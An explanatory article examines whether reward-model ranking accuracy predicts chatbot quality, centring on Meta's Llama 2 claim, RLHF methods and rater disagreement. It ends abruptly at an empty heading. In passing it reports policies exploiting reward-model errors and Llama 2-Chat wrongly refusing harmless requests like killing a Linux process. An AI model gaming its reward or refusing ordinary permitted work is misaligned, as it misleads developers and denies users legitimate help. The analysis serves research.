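# How reward model accuracy on ranking tasks relates to chatbot quality

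## How a chatbot is trained with a model that ranks answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a chatbot's answer and outputs a single number rating how good the answer is. Developers train reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use the scores to improve the chatbot. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

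The standard test of a reward model uses pairs of answers that people have already compared. Researchers measure the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Whether a higher percentage means a better chatbot depends a good deal on how the training method uses the scores. In 2023, the developers of Meta's Llama 2 argued that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chatbot.

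### The pipeline

A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method for turning such a model into a chatbot, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations (about 10,000 in the original recipe) until it reliably replies to instructions.

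Next, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and a person compares them to produce preference pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Some projects also ask how much better the winner is, but most discard this before training and keep only which answer won. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, since the preferred one only has to be better than the other.

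Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The layer converts the copy's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They train the reward model on the preference pairs, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Researchers call the chatbot the policy and write it as π(y | x), a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x.

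Training recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, uses a growing share of the computing power. Reward models are still used where no program can check the answer. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1 combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

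People supply comparisons, but the reward model has to output scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength p and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

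Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity as log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred))) in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models.

Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and a labeller prefers an answer with specific advice to a vague one. The reward model scores the specific answer 1.5 and the vague one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss would also be about 2.7 times as steep, so a pair in the wrong order has a larger effect on the model's parameters than a pair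 in the right order. A pair in the right order still affects the parameters, because widening its gap would reduce the loss further, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so adding a different constant c(x) to the scores for each prompt x would not change the loss either, because (r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). If an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the cooking answer is therefore not necessarily better. The constants will not be wholly arbitrary, since a single network produces both scores, but the loss does not control them.

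The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. It gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent, for example, a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

### Ranking accuracy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal definition of the standard test. They assume a ground truth reward r_G, the true quality that the reward model r is meant to estimate. Take a prompt x and a distribution D over unordered pairs of answers to it. The ranking accuracy of r is then

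acc(r) = E over {y, y′} from D of 1[sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′))],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the true order. For a set of prompts, one takes the mean. Nobody can observe r_G for an ordinary chatbot conversation, so in practice a human label or an automatic check of correctness stands in for it.

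A reward model's accuracy means little unless we know which pairs of answers it was tested on. The same model can have high accuracy on pairs that contrast a good answer with a terrible one and low accuracy on pairs of two decent answers. Accuracy also depends on the test format. RewardBench 2 mostly uses one right answer and three wrong ones, and counts a success only when the right answer gets the top score. Random guessing would get 25% in this format and 50% on pairs, so percentages from the two formats are not comparable.

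Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Replacing every score r with f(r), where f is any strictly increasing function, preserves the order of the scores for each prompt, so accuracy doesn't change. This holds even if f differs from prompt to prompt. For example, multiplying both scores in the pair about sleep by 0.01 shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.01. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice falls from 73% to 50.25%, and the loss rises to 0.69, practically that of a coin toss. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking is still right. Accuracy also ignores how serious a mistake is, so ranking two nearly equal answers in the wrong order lowers it as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a helpful one.

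How much this matters depends on how developers go on to use the scores.

### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The chatbot generates N answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The output depends only on which answer scores highest, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

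Rejection sampling starts in the same way, typically with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, but the developers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, using the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. If they select the best answer to each prompt, again only the order of the scores matters. If they instead select the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt also matters. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The top five answers overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose answers score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Adding 1 to each of these four scores would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but put all four answers in the top five.

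### Policy gradient with a KL penalty

Policy gradient methods are the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers. The objective is to maximise

The chatbot π is trained to give responses that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, which is usually a copy of the chatbot from before this training. Training maximizes this quantity: E over prompts x of [ E over y from π(· | x) of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ]. Here E is an average, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, KL measures how much the chatbot's response probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that difference is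 penalized.

The first term is the average score, which is a proxy reward because it stands in for the ground truth reward that the developers care about. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the policy before this stage. KL divergence measures that movement. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers from the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without some restraint like this, training can push the policy towards odd, badly written answers that get high scores.

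The size of the differences between scores matters here. The objective has an exact solution, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally probable and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β = 0.1. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt has no effect, because Z(x) cancels it.

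Actual training approaches this solution in small steps, and the gaps between scores decide the direction of each step. The variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's score with the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes the answer's probability up or down. Consider two reward models that put four answers in the same order:

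| Answer | Score from model 1 | Advantage | Score from model 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.67 |
| C | 0 | −1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| D | −1 | −2.67 | −5 | −8 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same ranking accuracy on these answers, whatever the correct ranking is. But training with model 1 makes the chatbot less likely to give answer C, while training with model 2 makes it more likely.

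Two other common variants are GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the overall scale of the scores but not their relative spacing, so C would still go down under one model and up under the other. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected score and limits how far a single update can move the policy. In all of these variants, the training signal is affected by reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's likely answers, which accuracy does not measure.

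### Labelling pairs for DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the reinforcement learning loop. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above. Solving that equation for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is a constant for each prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

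−log σ(β log[π(preferred | x)/π_ref(preferred | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)]).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. This does not require a separate reward model, but human comparisons are expensive, and developers can have a reward model produce the labels instead. They generate several answers, score them with the model, and mark a high scorer as preferred and a low scorer as rejected. Standard DPO then uses only the order of the scores, while some related methods, such as REBEL, also use the size of the gap between them. According to Lambert, several comparisons have found that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but it is still widely used because it is simple.

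### On-policy and off-policy answers

These methods also differ in which answers the reward model scores. An answer is on-policy if it comes from the policy being trained, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as another company's model or a human writer. In policy gradient training, every scored answer is on-policy or very nearly so, and the answers change as the policy changes. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. People who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

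Researchers have not settled how much DPO needs on-policy pairs. Tülu 3's developers, who released the open model in 2024, found that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. A year later, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams instead paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a tiny one, because they thought the contrast between the two answers mattered more than which models wrote them.

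Benchmarks mostly contain off-policy answers, meaning answers that don't come from the model being trained. Those in RewardBench 2 come from 20 different models and some human writers. Razin and colleagues point out that in policy gradient training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's answers look very different from these.

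### What counts as a better chatbot

Chatbot quality has no single measure either. The most direct approach is to ask people. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Evaluators often turn such votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a model that leads by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that Elo is based on the Bradley–Terry model. A chatbot's rating and an answer's reward are therefore the same kind of score, estimated from choices between two answers.

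Votes are slow to gather, so many researchers use a strong language model to choose between the answers instead. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are well-known tests that work this way. These judges are cheap but have known biases. For example, GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own.

Task benchmarks use problems with checkable answers instead of preferences, such as the school mathematics questions in GSM8K or the instructions in IFEval, which a short program can verify. Their scores are also noisy. The Olmo 3 team found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its benchmarks even with the set-up held constant, so a one-point gain from a new reward model may be noise.

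Lambert observes that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can noticeably raise a model's results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena without a matching improvement in harder skills. A reward model that has learned what people like to read could therefore raise a chatbot's vote share without improving its mathematics.

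## Llama 2: the claim that a more accurate reward model gives a better chatbot

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, versions of these models tuned for conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how they collected over a million human comparisons, trained two reward models on them, and used these to improve the chatbot through five successive versions. In the section on reward modelling, they claim that a better reward model gives a better chatbot.

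### The argument

The claim closes a paragraph about scaling. The team trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons that came in each week and plotted their accuracy. Larger models generally ranked more accurately than smaller ones on the same data, accuracy generally rose with more data, and the curves had not levelled off. More comparisons would therefore probably buy more accuracy. To explain why this accuracy is worth having, Touvron and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

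1. Ranking accuracy is among the best available indicators of how good the finished chatbot will be.
2. How to evaluate a chatbot thoroughly is an open research question.
3. Evaluating a reward model is easier, because "the ranking task of the reward has no ambiguity".
4. Therefore, with everything else equal, an improvement in the reward model translates directly into an improvement in Llama 2-Chat.

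The conclusion is a causal claim, which steps 2 and 3 can't support on their own because they only concern measurement. A developer can also measure a reward model's parameter count unambiguously, but that doesn't mean adding parameters improves the chatbot. Only step 1 links ranking to chatbot quality, and the team reports no separate experiment for it.

Whether the claim holds also depends on what "everything else" includes. It presumably covers the starting chatbot, the prompts, the training algorithm and the length of training. If it also covers every other property of the reward model, such as the spread of its scores, the claim is more plausible but rarely applies, because almost any change that improves a reward model's ranking also changes its scores in other ways. If it doesn't, the claim is false in general, because training with two reward models that rank answers identically can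 move the same answer's probability in opposite directions.

The phrase "no ambiguity" also has two readings. The weaker reading is that the metric is well defined. An annotator marked one answer as preferred, and the reward model either scores that answer higher or doesn't, so any two engineers would compute the same percentage. This is true, and it is an advantage over judging a chatbot's essays, but it would be equally true if the annotators had chosen their preferred answers at random.

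On the stronger reading, each pair has a right answer and the label records it. The conclusion depends on something like this, because otherwise a reward model that matches more labels need not be a better judge of quality. Several details of the project count against this reading. Annotators had to pick a winner even when they could not tell the answers apart, and the lowest grade of preference on their form was "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues partly attribute the low accuracy on similar answers to annotators' subjectivity. When three raters later compared finished chatbots for helpfulness, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement.

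### The comparisons and the accuracy figures

Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the chatbot, chose one, and graded how much better it was. The team collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091. It added selected public data from sources such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Stack Exchange.

Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, because instructions for building a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. In 18% of the safety comparisons they preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one, in 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The team excluded all comparisons in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people will also find the safer answer better. This made the ranking task less ambiguous than the annotators' actual choices.

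Helpfulness and safety can pull in different directions, so the team trained one reward model for each. It tested both on 1,000 comparisons held back from each batch, with these results:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
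| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, scored 58.6% on the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% on the safety pairs, and two public reward models scored even lower. The helpfulness model did much better on some outside datasets, scoring 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on a Stanford set from Reddit. Meta's pairs were probably harder because both answers usually came from closely related chatbots.

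Both averages average out a steep decline in accuracy from clear cases to near ties. The safety average of 64.5% is possible only if more than half of the test pairs fell into the two closest grades. As Llama 2-Chat improved during the project, annotators more often saw two good answers, so near ties became more common and clear winners less common.

This makes average accuracy hard to compare over time. With the same accuracy in each grade, the helpfulness model would average 66.0% on a test set with equal numbers of pairs in the four grades, and 61.7% on one with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its pairs in the grades from clearest to closest.

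Touvron and colleagues add that accuracy on pairs of clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot. They report no experiment on this, but it is plausible, since confusing a terrible answer with a good one does more harm than confusing two good ones. It also qualifies their claim that a more accurate reward model gives a better chatbot. Near ties are so common that ranking them better would raise average accuracy considerably, but by their account it should help the chatbot less.

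### Raising accuracy also changed the scores

The team used the annotators' grades to modify the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m).

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the two answers. In the stronger of two versions, it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. If the preferred answer in a "significantly better" pair scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with this one. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart long after their order is right.

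In the team's test on helpfulness data, the larger margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and lowered it on the closest pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. The larger margin also moved the reward scores towards two extremes, with fewer in the middle. Touvron and colleagues recommend further work on calibration because PPO can be sensitive to a change in the distribution of rewards.

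The team added a second term to the safety reward model's loss, which trained it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Average ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers the model identified, at a cut-off score of 0.5, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

That second figure matters because the reinforcement learning stage used the safety scores as absolute numbers. If a prompt was tagged for possible unsafe content, or the safety model scored the answer below 0.15, the chatbot received the safety score as its reward. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. Adding the same amount to every safety score would change which answers fell below 0.15 without changing ranking accuracy.

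### How the project limited the damage from errors

Llama 2-Chat did improve from version to version, and the team worked in ways that made the reward models fairly safe to rely on. The most important was probably collecting new comparisons regularly. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a new distribution of answers, so before each new round of tuning they collected preferences on answers from the latest chatbots.

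The Llama 2 team used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, RLHF-V4. The largest chatbot generated all the candidate answers, and the smaller chatbots learned from the selected ones. Within a round, every candidate came from the chatbot as it was at the start of that round, so a mistakenly high score could only promote an answer the chatbot already gave. The team then added PPO, which can push the chatbot further toward answers with mistakenly high scores because it updates the chatbot between batches. The team limited this with a KL penalty, ran PPO for only 200 to 400 iterations, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

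The team also checked whether the reward models' scores matched human judgments. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the human rating. Citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, Touvron and colleagues also scored their chatbots with a more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no divergence between it and their main reward models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the main reward models had also learned partly from public data, so they may have shared some of the general model's errors.

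Comparisons with ChatGPT were more independent. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat ahead on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the final version still won over 60% of the time. On a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, human raters gave the 70-billion-parameter version 36% wins and 31.5% ties, or about 53% wins if ties are excluded. Its share of wins with human raters rose from 36% to 44% when the team removed the standing instructions it had given ChatGPT.

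None of these checks isolates the effect of ranking accuracy. Between versions, the team changed the reward model, the chatbot, the prompts, the pool of selected answers and eventually the training algorithm. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all previous rounds, which suggests that the reward model was not the main cause.

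No run in the project compared chatbots that differed only in the accuracy of their reward model. One experiment did vary a single factor, the amount of safety data used to train the chatbot. The team trained six chatbots on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the helpfulness score stayed level, but wrongful refusals became more common.

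*RS-DPO* (2024), a paper on combining rejection sampling with DPO, includes a small test of that kind. It compared two reward models with the same architecture, trained on different amounts of preference data. The better reward model produced better chatbots under rejection sampling, PPO and the combined method. The effect was modest for rejection sampling, where in one comparison the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 68.2% to 71.0%, with an uncertainty of about 2.7 points on each figure. The weaker reward model hurt PPO more. This supports the general idea behind the Llama 2 claim, but *RS-DPO* also notes that weaker reward models often give most answers scores near the mean, so part of the difference may come from the spread of the scores.

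### Six assumptions

To get from "this reward model ranks more pairs correctly" to "this reward model will produce a better chatbot", one has to assume roughly the following:

1. Labels have a right answer. If people are evenly split over a pair, a reward model that matches the recorded label has matched one person's choice, and it may be no better at judging quality.
2. Test pairs resemble the answers that the reward model meets in training. Weekly collection kept this approximately true for Llama 2. Even so, rejection sampling selects the most extreme score among many answers, and a test on random pairs contains few such extremes.
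3. All ranking errors cost about the same, since accuracy counts them all equally.
4. Only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-N but not in PPO.
5. Optimisation stays mild. The harder training pushes towards high scores, the more weight it puts on any answer that the reward model scores too highly.
6. What raters prefer is what quality means. On factual questions, Touvron and colleagues noticed cases where both chatbots were correct and the raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style. Their human evaluation also had no prompts about coding or reasoning, so a reward model could do well by these raters without improving either.

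Llama 2's developers did not need all six assumptions to hold exactly. Fresh data and moderate training brought the second and fifth closer to true, and rejection sampling made the fourth true for most of the project. The claim is weaker for a team that trains longer against an older reward model.

### An example with 16 answers

Simple arithmetic shows how much the severity of an error can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 16 answers to a prompt and their true order is certain. The answers form 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs.

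Reward model A ranks the worst of 16 answers first and puts the other 15 in the correct order. It gets only the 15 pairs containing the worst answer wrong, so its accuracy is 105/120, or 87.5%. Reward model B puts the best eight answers first, in the correct order, but reverses the order of the other eight. It gets the 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs among those eight wrong, so its accuracy is 92/120, or 76.7%. Best-of-16 returns the worst answer with model A and the best answer with model B.

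The gap depends on how many answers the developers sample. Give the best answer a quality of 16, the next 15, and so on down to 1, then draw N different answers at random from the 16 and keep the one with the highest score. The average quality of the selected answer is:

| Answers drawn (N) | Model A, 87.5% accurate | Model B, 76.7% accurate | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
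| 4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

With two answers, model A makes fewer mistakes than B, but its mistakes are worse, so B already does slightly better on average. The gap grows with more answers, because the bad answer that A ranks first is more likely to be drawn, and A selects it whenever it is. At N = 8 this happens half the time, and A's selections average less than the 8.5 expected from choosing at random. B's mistakes matter only if every answer drawn comes from the bottom eight, and the chance of that at N = 8 is 1 in 12,870.

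Real reward models probably don't make errors in such a neat pattern. But the example shows that a single answer with a badly inflated score can outweigh a large advantage in accuracy, and that it does more harm as the number of samples grows. A developer who knew only the two accuracy figures would choose the wrong model for every N in the table.

### Objective mismatch

Later in 2023, Lambert and Calandra disagreed with the Llama 2 developers in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They argue that RLHF suffers from objective mismatch, meaning developers optimise each part of the system for its own target and assume that success on one target carries over to the next.

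The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a robot learns to predict how its actions will change its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan. The model is trained to predict accurately in general, but the task depends on its accuracy in the situations the plan passes through. A model with smaller average errors can therefore lead to worse control. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of Lambert's later teaching material, calls the problem in RLHF "the same mismatch, one level up" because developers train the reward model to classify preferences but want it to produce a good policy.

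Lambert and Calandra identify three connections that can fail. The policy may exploit errors in the reward model, raising its score without improving. The preferences behind the reward model may not match the chatbot's intended use or its developers' tests. Training may also raise the reward while damaging abilities that the reward model does not measure. They note that developers, especially of large models, often look for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, and treat those runs as successful. They consider a reward model good if its scores correlate well with later evaluations, even if it is harder to train against.

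One of their examples is Llama 2-Chat, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary way to stop a program. Touvron and colleagues had found similar refusals in their own tests. When trained with all the safety data, the chatbot wrongly refused only about 0.05% of prompts in the helpfulness test set, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

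The example shows that good average scores can coexist with an obvious fault, but it does not settle the dispute. The chatbot may have learned to refuse because its reward models ranked answers to such prompts badly, and more accuracy on those prompts would then have helped. But the reward models may instead have accurately reproduced the preferences of overly cautious annotators. If so, more accuracy would have made the refusals worse.

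In a position paper without new experiments, Lambert and Calandra mainly argue that nobody has proved the assumed correlation between a policy's reward and its performance elsewhere. They do not show that the correlation is weak, and they acknowledge that RLHF worked well enough in products such as ChatGPT to deserve heavy investment. They recommend holding the evaluation fixed while studying changes in reward models, and testing reward models for consistency, calibration and resistance to adversarial inputs. They add that DPO removes one of the gaps by tying the reward model and the policy together, but that the choice of preference data and evaluations remains a problem.

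### What changed in Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta still used a reward model for Llama 3, but for a narrower purpose. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained one reward model to cover different capabilities, whereas Llama 2 had separate ones for helpfulness and safety. Meta also removed the margin term from the loss because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

The Llama 3 team also removed near ties, training only on pairs whose winner annotators had graded "better" or "significantly better", the top two of four grades. For some prompts, annotators also edited the winning answer or asked the model to refine it, and the edited version was ranked above the original two. These changes seem to address the doubt about whether labels have a right answer, since annotators felt fairly sure about the remaining pairs. Filtering the test set the same way would also raise measured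 accuracy. The Llama 2 helpfulness model, for example, averaged 63.2% on all pairs but at least 67.5% in each of the two clearer grades.

In each of six rounds, the team used the reward model for rejection sampling, then trained the chatbot with DPO directly on the human comparisons, mainly the most recent ones. It had also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. The team therefore no longer used the reward model's scores to compute a policy gradient, and rejection sampling depended only on how the scores ranked the responses.

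The team also used the reward scores to clean its training data, a more demanding use because it meant comparing scores across different prompts. It counted an example as high quality if its reward was in the top quarter. It also had a Llama 3 model grade the same examples. The two methods often disagreed, and the team got the best recall on its internal test by keeping any example that either method rated highly. This suggests that the reward model alone was not a sufficient measure of quality.

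Meta's announcement of Llama 4, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with fresh answers from the policy, then light DPO. Meta used Llama models as judges to find easy examples and removed more than half of the fine-tuning data for the released models. While training Behemoth, the largest model, it also filtered out prompts with zero advantage, where the scores gave no reason to prefer one sampled answer to another. The policy learns nothing from such prompts, however accurate the reward model is on a benchmark.

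Meta did not describe a reward model for Llama 4 or report a ranking accuracy. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, gives no details of a Llama 4 reward model either. There is therefore no published evidence on whether Meta still considered ranking accuracy a guide to chatbot quality.

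## Human preference labels: whether the ranking task has a right answer

The Llama 2 argument holds only if preference pairs have a right answer and raters' preferences are a good measure of quality. Many preference datasets store only one label per pair, which hides disagreement between raters. Disagreement is common in datasets that keep every vote.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the causes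 in samples of the split pairs. A pair can have several causes, and this table leaves out the two rarest:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
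| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Some disagreement comes from rater error, such as missing a false statement. Those pairs have a right answer, which more careful raters would find. When two answers are equally good, neither is the right choice, and the votes are effectively random. When raters differ in taste, each may be correctly reporting a stable preference. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. When a prompt is underspecified, the better answer depends on what the user meant. A chatbot asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server can reasonably introduce itself as one or display a command prompt.

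Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. But sorting the disagreements by cause also required judgement. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Better procedures can remove some disagreement. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer instructions raised the share of non-conflicting comparisons between raters from 63% to 75%. Three PhD-level annotators who ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. However, discussion can also produce agreement by pressuring the person in the minority to give in.

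Developers can also choose pairs that do have a right answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check in which three PhD students relabelled 50 pairs from the RewardBench test suite that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. The students' majority vote matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. The "no ambiguity" claim can therefore be nearly true of a curated benchmark, even though it is far from true of the everyday comparisons that Meta collected.

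### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of raters prefer the same one, and the test set records the vote of one randomly chosen rater. A reward model that always picks the majority's answer scores about 70%. No model can reliably score higher without information about who cast each vote.

The limit also compresses differences below it. If a reward model picks the majority's answer in a share a of the pairs, its expected accuracy is

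0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.

If people split 70–30 on every pair, a reward model that picks the majority's answer 80% of the time has an accuracy of 62%, and one that picks it 90% of the time has an accuracy of 66%. The Llama 2 helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's test pairs, which under the same assumption would mean that it sided with the majority in 83% of them. The real pairs ranged from clear cases to near ties, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a reward model with an accuracy in the sixties isn't necessarily poor.

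Recording more votes per pair raises the limit. If three independent raters vote on each pair and the majority sets the label, the label matches the wider population's preference 78% of the time, rising to 84% with five raters and 90% with nine. The same reward model would therefore score higher on a dataset with more raters per pair.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of raters who sided with the majority in several datasets. It was 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries. These figures roughly indicate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach when scored against single votes, but small panels distort them. Four raters choosing at random between two responses would produce an average majority share of 69%. MultiPref's figure is presumably lower than that because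 its raters could also declare ties.

If disagreement is random error around one true answer, we can correct for it. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, does this for judgements with three possible outcomes. It assumes that each rater finds the true answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the two wrong outcomes at random. Two raters then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2. The observed agreement of 71.7% gives r ≈ 0.839, so even a perfect judge would match a single rater only 83.9% of the time. After correction, the automatic judge's raw agreement of 60.3% becomes an estimated 68.9% agreement with the true answer. The correction is valid only if there is a true answer, and we can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether raters made mistakes or wanted different things.

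Accuracy also varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model with people's votes and reports 87.5% accuracy in mathematics, against 71.5% to 74.2% in coding, miscellaneous and general prompts. Code can also be checked, yet accuracy in coding was only 73.9%, so having right answers may not explain the higher figure in mathematics. The mathematics figure is based on 120 pairs, so it is uncertain by about six points either way.

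### What averaging over many pairs can cancel

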